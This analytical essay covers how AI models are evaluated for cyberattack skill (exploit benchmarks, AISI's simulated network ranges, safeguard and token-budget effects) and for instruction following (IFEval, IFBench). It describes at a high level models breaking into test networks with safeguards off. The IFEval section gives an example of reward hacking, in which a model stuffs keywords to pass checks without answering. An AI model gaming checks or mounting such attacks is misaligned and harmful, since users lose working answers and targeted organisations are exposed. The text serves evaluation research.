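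The grader runs the model's input on two versions of the program, from before and after the fix. Both versions contain extra checks, called sanitizers, which crash the program when it misuses memory. An input passes only if the old version crashes and the fixed one doesn't, which shows that the model triggered the intended flaw rather than another one. The method is reliable, but it restricts the benchmark to errors that sanitizers can detect, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. The benchmark therefore leaves out flaws such as a website showing one customer another customer's bills.

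In the original evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the full set, reproducing 17.9% of the vulnerabilities. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 when it could reason at length, compared with 7.7% when it reasoned very little. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current systems, but their failures help show what makes a task hard. For the two models that the CyberGym team examined, success fell to around 10% when the reference input was longer than 100 bytes, as it is for nearly two-thirds of the tasks. A long input usually means that the program runs complicated checks on what it receives, and the model has to pass them all to reach the flaw.

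After finding an input that crashes a program, an attacker still needs an exploit, which uses the underlying flaw to take some control of the computer. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this step with 898 tasks. In each task, the model gets an input that triggers a flaw and has to develop it into a working exploit. A flag is placed where only somebody with unauthorized control can read it. Because the model could reach the flag through an easier flaw, a second AI agent reads the record of each success to check that the model used the flaw it was given.

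The team ran every task with the usual defences off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. One of these defences shuffles the layout of a program's memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. The table shows the results for the two strongest models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
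|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| Browser engine (V8) | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences evidently help a lot, but probably less than the table suggests. Each model had one attempt per task, and the team repeated only the successes. Some of those successes were lucky, so a few would have been failures on a second attempt even with the defences off.

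The totals also depend on what counts as a success. Mythos Preview captured the flag in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, by exploiting a different flaw from the one the task specified. The benchmark counts these as failures so that it compares models on the same flaws, but a real attacker could use any flaw that worked. If every captured flag counted, Mythos Preview would score 226 and GPT-5.5 would score 210, a much smaller gap than in the official totals.

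Nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because the team has no working exploit for many of the tasks and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, which is about 17% of the total but an unknown, larger share of those that can be solved. Across all models and runs, including some longer ones, the team recorded 239 different solutions.

### Whole attacks

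Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but go wrong when they have to put such tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Its scenarios therefore follow an attack from beginning to end. Each one uses an attack tree, a diagram of the possible steps and what must be in place before each can work. Irregular argues that tests of single tasks hide these failures and so underestimate the risk, but such tests seem more likely to overestimate it, because a model that passes every task but can't connect them will look more dangerous than it is.

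Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On a suite of 22 narrower challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once, which is a more generous measure than an average over attempts.

Irregular also ran FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the challenges rated Easy, 15% of those rated Medium and 17% of those rated Hard. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved a challenge rated Elite. The newer model is clearly better, but the older model did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. People and models may find different things difficult, or there may be too few challenges at each rating to give a stable success rate.

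### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can safely try a long attack. AISI's range The Last Ones represents a company's network, and the model must get through it to a protected internal database and steal sensitive data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scoring, which divides the attack into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones.

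In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relays AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview is less certain, because chance could easily produce a gap of 6 to 3 in ten runs each, as in the earlier example. Better evidence is that the newer version completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had completed it before.

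### Partial credit

No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026, so a pass-or-fail score would have been zero for every model before then and could not have shown that any of them was improving. Long before that, models differed in how many steps they completed.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 in all, and its three complete attempts account for 96 of them. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. One possible explanation is that the attack has a hard stretch just past the middle, which Mythos Preview sometimes got through and Opus 4.6 never did.

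*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to ten capture-the-flag challenges. In preliminary tests, no model captured the final flag in any of them. The team used published solutions to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on the machine. Language models summarized the record of each attempt and judged which checkpoints it had reached. The best of ten models completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. Models did best on common types of challenge and worst on those that needed an unusual discovery. The team excluded expensive models to keep costs down, so the 35% figure does not measure the best systems available.

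Partial credit can also be misleading because some steps are much harder than others. A model that completes 16 of 32 steps is not necessarily halfway to a full attack. When the checkpoints come from a published solution, models earn points for following that solution, and a model that finds a shortcut could lose points.

Recording where a model stopped can prevent a serious misreading of its failure. AISI built Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed the test after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The attempt therefore gave no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, or about whether factories and power stations were safe from it.

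### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building it, and CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

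The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a route through it that AISI planted. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. The security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security design.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a test network that represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for corporate systems, management and research. The AI model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login for it. AISI tells the model to obtain the scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research domain, but gives no hints about how to do it.

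Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut one other run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI also saw behaviour that none of its earlier ranges had produced. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

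Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 76% (95% Wilson interval). A larger uncertainty is how the models would do on a different network, since every run attacked the same one.

AISI listed many other limits. The models ran without their safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no human or AI defenders watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections, which includes a feature that guards stored passwords, because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. It also had no cloud services, which AISI noted is unusual for a company today.

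A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have been able to reach only after breaking into other machines. They still had no passwords, but the test largely skipped the stage of getting in from outside. AISI plans a new version with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

The mistake weakens the claim that the models can break into a hardened company from the outside. It matters less for the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. The lack of defenders is a more serious gap, because an attack that lasts 15 or 42 hours gives a security team a long time to notice it.

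### How quickly the tests wear out

A fixed set of vulnerabilities becomes a less useful test as it ages. Once developers publish a fix, descriptions of the flaw spread online, and later models may train on them. About 90% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities come from a collection that ends in July 2024, so a current model may have trained on descriptions of most of them.

CyberGym looked for this effect by comparing success on flaws that became public before and after each model's training data ended. It found no significant difference for any of four models, but the groups of newer flaws were small. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the 1,365 older flaws and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones (p = 0.13). The 95% Wilson interval for the newer flaws runs from about 3% to 11%, so GPT-4.1's success rate on unfamiliar flaws could be the same as on older ones or two-thirds lower.

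Old software also becomes less realistic as a target, because the defences around it change. ExploitGym therefore takes browser flaws only from the period after an important protection became standard. People also keep finding flaws in old versions of a program, so a model may know of one that became public after the flaw it is supposed to exploit, and use that instead.

The tests also become too easy. By May 2026, AISI's narrow cyber suite could barely measure the best models. Only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the company's own figure of 100% on ExploitBench, which is a different benchmark from ExploitGym. After Mythos Preview's results, AISI warned that ranges without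 defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

### Whether the scores overstate or understate the danger

Sceptics argue that high scores on these tests exaggerate the threat. One of their arguments, reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not cause a catastrophe. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the public got a more restricted system than the evaluators did. When the ExploitGym team turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of tasks, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The lack of a catastrophe may only mean that the filters worked, or that attackers hadn't yet learned to use the model.

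The sceptics' better argument is that tests can leave out defenders. AISI's first ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so a model could try one thing after another until something worked. A real company might lock it out after the first clumsy attempt. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a design that adds AI agents as defenders. Models could score much lower in such a test, and their ranking might also change, since stealth and speed are different skills.

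Other evidence suggests that the tests understate what models can do. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though many real attackers would use them that way. The tests also fail to keep up with the models, and even AISI's experts expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for models much longer than it did.

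Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that Zero Energy, a simulated network, may also be more secure than many companies' real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He also warned that the result doesn't prove that a model can reliably break into any hardened organization or escape a capable security team.

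On balance, the scores probably understate technical skill at breaking in. They probably overstate the chance of success against an organization with a good security team, though nobody can say by how much until tests with defenders are common. They provide almost no evidence about other parts of cyberwarfare, such as holding access for months or choosing when to strike.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

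Newly discovered vulnerabilities in real software provide a check from outside the benchmarks. A model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had reported, and the software's developers can confirm whether the flaw is real.

CyberGym produced some of this evidence by accident. In 759 cases, a model's input crashed the fixed version of a program, so either the input triggered something other than the flaw in the task or the fix was incomplete. CyberGym tested these inputs on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused crashes. Removing duplicates left nine previously unreported flaws, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average.

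The team then had two models search the current versions of 431 projects, with no description of what to look for. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to 7 confirmed new flaws. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which led to 22. Four flaws appeared in both sets, so the search found 25 in all and brought the total to 34.

GPT-5 had also done better than GPT-4.1 on the benchmark, and the team concludes that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world skill. The agreement is encouraging, but with only two models, the rankings would match half the time by chance. The discoveries are stronger evidence, because models that failed about four-fifths or more of the benchmark's tasks still found flaws that years of automated testing and human review had missed.

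Discoveries can show that a skill exists outside the test, but they are much less useful for comparing models. Nobody knows how many flaws the models overlooked, so the number found can't be turned into a success rate. That number also grows with the money spent on searching and the time people spend confirming the results. And a crash may be of little use to an attacker, as ExploitGym's many failed attempts suggest.

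### Defence needs its own tests

The skills these benchmarks measure are useful to defenders too. A company that can turn a flaw into a working exploit knows that the flaw is serious and can fix it first. But a high score for attack doesn't show that a model can defend, because defence also includes tasks such as repairing software, watching a network for intruders and restoring systems after a break-in.

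Repairs are also harder to grade. An exploit has to work only once, and a flag proves that it did. A good repair has to remove the flaw, leave the rest of the program working and introduce no new flaws. A model could stop a program from crashing on a malicious image by making it reject all images, and a grader that checked only for the crash would pass the repair. CyberGym leaves out repairs for similar reasons. Grading them would have required new tests and a common way to run each project's existing ones.

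While checking the unexpected crashes, they found 18 cases in which the developers' official fix had not fully removed the flaw, which shows how easily a bad repair can go unnoticed. Separate benchmarks for repair, such as PatchAgent with 178 tasks, have the same problem, because even a grader that runs the original malicious input and all of a project's own tests can approve a fix that fails on a slightly different input.

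## How budgets, tools and settings change a score

An evaluator chooses the agent harness a model uses, how long the model may work, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards stay on. The score depends on these choices as well as on the model, so a failed attempt shows only that the model failed in that set-up.

A model's score can depend heavily on the tools it is given. The security company XBOW tested how well Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the model's performance fell more when it lost access to a running copy of the target than when it lost the target's source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. An evaluator who supplied only the code would have underrated the model.

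The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 40% in ten attempts and about 92% in 50.

### Token budgets

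Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, a model can use. Until recently the exact limit made little difference, because most models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed models 1,000 turns. They found that recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens but not with a limit of 10 million.

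In these tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that pace, the model would need roughly 650 million tokens to reach 50%, so an evaluator has no obvious point at which to stop raising the budget.

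The pattern may not hold outside cyber tasks, the only kind AISI and Irregular tested. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software engineering tasks. Part of the improvement may also come from the harness, which has to help a model keep track of a very long attempt.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose ten attempts at $10 each produce two successes, or $50 per success. If ten attempts at $30 each produce eight successes, each success costs $37.50. If ten at $60 each produce nine, each costs about $67. The middle budget has the lowest cost per success, which helps in judging whether an attack would be worth an attacker's money. But the model succeeded more often with the largest budget, so its score at the middle budget understates what it can do.

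The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts with different models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a cyber-range test of 100 million tokens as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus attempt would cover about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. Comparing models at equal cost could therefore rank them differently from comparing them at equal tokens.

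### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI's cyber time horizon, like METR's time horizon, expresses a model's ability in terms of how long tasks take people. The estimate, which AISI updated in May 2026, depends heavily on a token limit.

AISI first gives each task in its narrow cyber suite a human time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs the models on the tasks and works out how their success depends on task length. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, and a logistic curve is a common way to describe this:

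P(t) = σ(s × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the task's length, measured as the time a human takes to do it, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and s sets how quickly the success rate falls each time the length doubles.

The evaluator next picks a success rate and finds the matching task length. AISI uses 80%, which is stricter than the 50% often used for time horizons. If s is 0.6, a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This estimate applies only to tasks like those in the suite, run with AISI's harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

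Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date and calculates how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it estimated eight months, a rate that multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

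The human times are a weak point, since other experts might have been faster or slower. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors in only the long tasks' times are worse, because those tasks matter most for recent models. If AISI's experts overestimated only those times, progress would look faster than it was. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured times for them.

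The trend is also based on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate of 4.7 months ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0. METR's data on software tasks give a similar figure, 4.2 months. This agreement makes it more likely that the fast growth is real, but the exact rate is still uncertain.

### Why AISI limits its models

The limit of 2.5 million tokens per task lets AISI compare new models with old ones under the same conditions. It also keeps success rates low enough to measure a horizon. To find an 80% horizon, an evaluator needs some tasks on which the model succeeds less than 80% of the time. The longest task in the suite takes a human about 12 hours, so if a model solves nearly every task, the data would look much the same whether its horizon were 20 hours or 200. Without the limit, AISI found success rates so high that it could not calculate a horizon. Even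 with the limit, the estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have very wide upper error bars.

A drawback of the limited budget is that the horizon understates what the models can do. It probably understates recent models more than older ones, because AISI found that recent models gain more from large budgets. If every model had a generous budget, the doubling time might therefore be shorter than 4.7 months.

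AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, 40 times the 2.5 million limit, because it wants to see how far a model can get. It expects performance would still improve with more. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. A limit of 2.5 million would have ended such a run after about 3% of its tokens, and AISI would probably have recorded a failure for a model that succeeded every time.

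### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark to test how well AI systems learn.

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared, with a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. Anything that makes a model forget what it has learned and explore again can therefore lower its score a lot.

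OpenAI had complained about this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

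OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and instead of dropping old moves, it used compaction, which summarizes earlier material when the record gets too long. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize itself ran both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features provided by the model's developer, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table rounds costs to the nearest $1,000.

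| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,000 | 98.4%, $18,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,000 | 98.4%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

The famous pair of figures compares the best result on each harness, and those results came at different levels of effort. Changing only the harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

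The smaller differences are less informative because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result. The scores of 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort may differ only by luck. Luck may also explain why Astra did worse on the Standard harness with low effort than with none. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but every result in the table cost more than that.

### Which score describes the model?

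The main argument for using the 62.7% score is that it allows a fair comparison, because every model gets the same interface. ARC Prize also thinks a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down and remember.

ARC Prize originally barred special harnesses because they can contain their designers' intelligence. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good reason to exclude software written for particular games, but a much weaker reason to exclude general memory features that contain no information about the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark.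 He grants that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

The argument for the 99.9% score is that it reflects how people use the model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also play badly, even if they were able to learn the game. On this view, the Standard harness isn't neutral, because it lowers the scores of models that learned to rely on the reasoning it discards.

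A widely shared comparison at launch set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly criticizes this comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had also improved a great deal when OpenAI gave it better memory. TNW also objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. This objection seems weak, since TNW acknowledges that any developer can use the same features.

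The line between a model and its harness also moves over time. *Chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, began as a technique outside researchers applied to GPT-3. OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts. The paper predicts that the best general ideas from today's harnesses will also be built into models.

The 62.7% figure is better for comparing companies' models, while the 99.9% figure better predicts what a developer would get on such games. Neither shows that Astra has general intelligence, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it does, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

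In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. In one maze game, it wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no such help.

### Refusals and safeguards

A grader that checks only for a captured flag can't distinguish a model that refused to attack from one that tried and failed. Suppose model A could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses half of those 60, while model B could solve 40 and refuses none. A will score 30 and B will score 40, although A is better at hacking.

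Safety filters may have changed the ranking on GDPx, a test of professional work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis said that safety filters had lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. When it left out the three fields where the filters were active (cybersecurity, biology and alignment), Astra came first. This is only suggestive, because leaving out those fields also removes any real differences in skill within them. Running the same tasks with the filters on and off would be a better test.

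Testers who want to measure dangerous skill switch safeguards off, because an attacker may find a way around them, or steal the model and run it without them. If the safeguards stayed on, a low score might reflect only how well they worked against the tester's particular requests.

The result is then a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with the product. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes this point about its own test. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter protections. OpenAI also requires extra vetting for customers who want broader access, so the released model doesn't behave the same way for everyone.

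To estimate the product's risk, an evaluator also needs to know how hard its safeguards are to get around. In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 from making any progress, but the team tested the filters against ordinary attempts, not attempts by someone determined to evade them.

### Comparison or ceiling

Comparing models requires a standard set-up, but finding out the most a model can do requires adapting the set-up to that model. This adaptation has no clear end, since another tool or a larger budget might always help. It also tends to favour the models that testers know best. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks its tests may slightly underestimate open models because it didn't tune the set-up for them.

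Searching for the best set-up can also inflate a score by chance. In the earlier example of 40 tasks, half easy for the model and half hard, the score typically varies by about 4.7 points between runs by chance. If an evaluator tried five settings that made no real difference and reported the best result, that result would be about 5.5 points too high on average. The usual remedy is to choose the settings on practice tasks and then run the real test on new ones.

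These choices may not be visible in the scores a company publishes. TNW reports that the magazine *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five results had changed after publication. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI explained the changes more charitably, saying that settings and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

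Evaluators can serve both purposes if they publish more than one number. ARC Prize now reports results from its two harnesses separately. For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used, so readers can compare models at any budget up to 100 million tokens. If a model's curve is still rising at the limit, the test ended too soon, and the score understates what the model could do with more tokens.

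## How tests of instruction following work and what they miss

A test of cyberattack skill can run for days on a simulated network. Instruction following is much quicker to test, because a single reply is often enough and a short program can grade it. But a program can check only a small part of what people ask for.

A lawyer might tell an AI agent to summarize a contract for a client in at most 50 words and save the summary as a draft email without sending it. The agent has to meet a format requirement (the word limit), understand what the lawyer meant (presumably a summary of the terms that matter to this client), and respect a limit on its authority (not sending the email). A program can count the words, but a person has to judge whether the summary suits the client. To check whether the agent would send the email, the test has to give it the ability to do so.

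### Instructions a program can check

Most later benchmarks of instruction following build on IFEval, which tests format. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* that human graders are slow and expensive, AI graders can be wrong, and nobody can say exactly when a reply meets an instruction like "write with a funny tone". They therefore used only verifiable instructions, which a short program can check. IFEval has 25 types of instruction, including word limits, required keywords, a set number of bullet points and a ban on commas.

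The benchmark has 541 prompts, each made by adding one to three randomly chosen instructions to a simple request. Randomly chosen instructions can conflict, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so the researchers used a language model to find illogical prompts, which they removed. They also had it reword the remaining prompts so that familiarity with one phrasing would not be mistaken for skill at following the instruction. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

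Even simple checks can give the wrong result. In one of IFEval's examples, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, it adds asterisks around the words, and a program that looks for the exact text will fail the reply. IFEval therefore has a strict score, which checks the reply as written, and a loose score, which passes the reply if any of eight versions of it passes. These versions keep or remove the bold markers, the first line and the last line. The loose score allows openings like "Sure, here it is", but it also passes some replies that break the instruction. If the limit is 50 words and a model writes 60, the reply still passes if its first line has at least ten words.

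IFEval also reports the share of individual instructions a model follows and the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. If a prompt has three instructions and a model follows each of them 90% of the time, independently, it passes the whole prompt 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. The pass rate would be 90% if the model always failed all three instructions together, and 70% if it never failed more than one at a time. With independent failures, the model would have to follow each instruction about 96.5% of the time to pass 90% of such prompts.

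GPT-4, which the team tested in November 2023, therefore has four IFEval scores.

| GPT-4 on IFEval | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompts | 76.9% | 79.3% |
| Single instructions | 83.6% | 85.4% |

A score labelled only "IFEval" could be any of these scores, and the highest is 8.5 points above the lowest. The choice of prompts also gives the strict score for whole prompts a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

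### A useless reply that passes

IFEval's programs don't check whether the reply does the task. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. A short reply that names the wrong person passes, because the program only counts the words.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example from a model that had learned to satisfy such checks. The prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model repeats the five words in bold and never gives a price. Such a reply can pass every check if it is long enough. This is reward hacking, because training had rewarded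 the model for passing the checks.

### Training to the test

IFEval has become too easy to distinguish good models from one another. Pyatkin and colleagues note that some models with only 2 billion parameters score above 80%. The ranking site LLM Stats lists a best score of 95.0% and an average of 84.4% across 64 models. These high scores could come from general skill at following format instructions or from practice on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B describes training data that combines machine-written requests with those same types of constraint.

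IFBench tests the general skill with 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts taken from real conversations between people and a chatbot. One constraint calls for two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. When the benchmark came out, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular constraints instead of the general skill. The drop in scores alone does not prove this. The team chose challenging constraints for IFBench, so even a model that had never been trained on IFEval's constraints would probably score lower on IFBench. Experiments in which researchers control what a model is trained on are better evidence.

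Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, trained small models on material derived from 433 of IFEval's prompts and tested them on the other 108. With one training method, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 71.2% to 90.7% on IFEval but only from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench, as one would expect from overfitting. With the same method, Llama-3.1-8B gained more on IFBench, where it rose from 22.5% to 36.4%, than on IFEval, where it had less room to improve and rose from 80.6% to 88.0%. Llama's gain on IFBench shows that practice on IFEval's constraints can help with new ones.

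Pyatkin and colleagues found that models can overfit even to the numbers in an instruction. For example, they trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained outside the tested range consistently did worse than models trained on it. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well as, or better than, training on the tested range alone.

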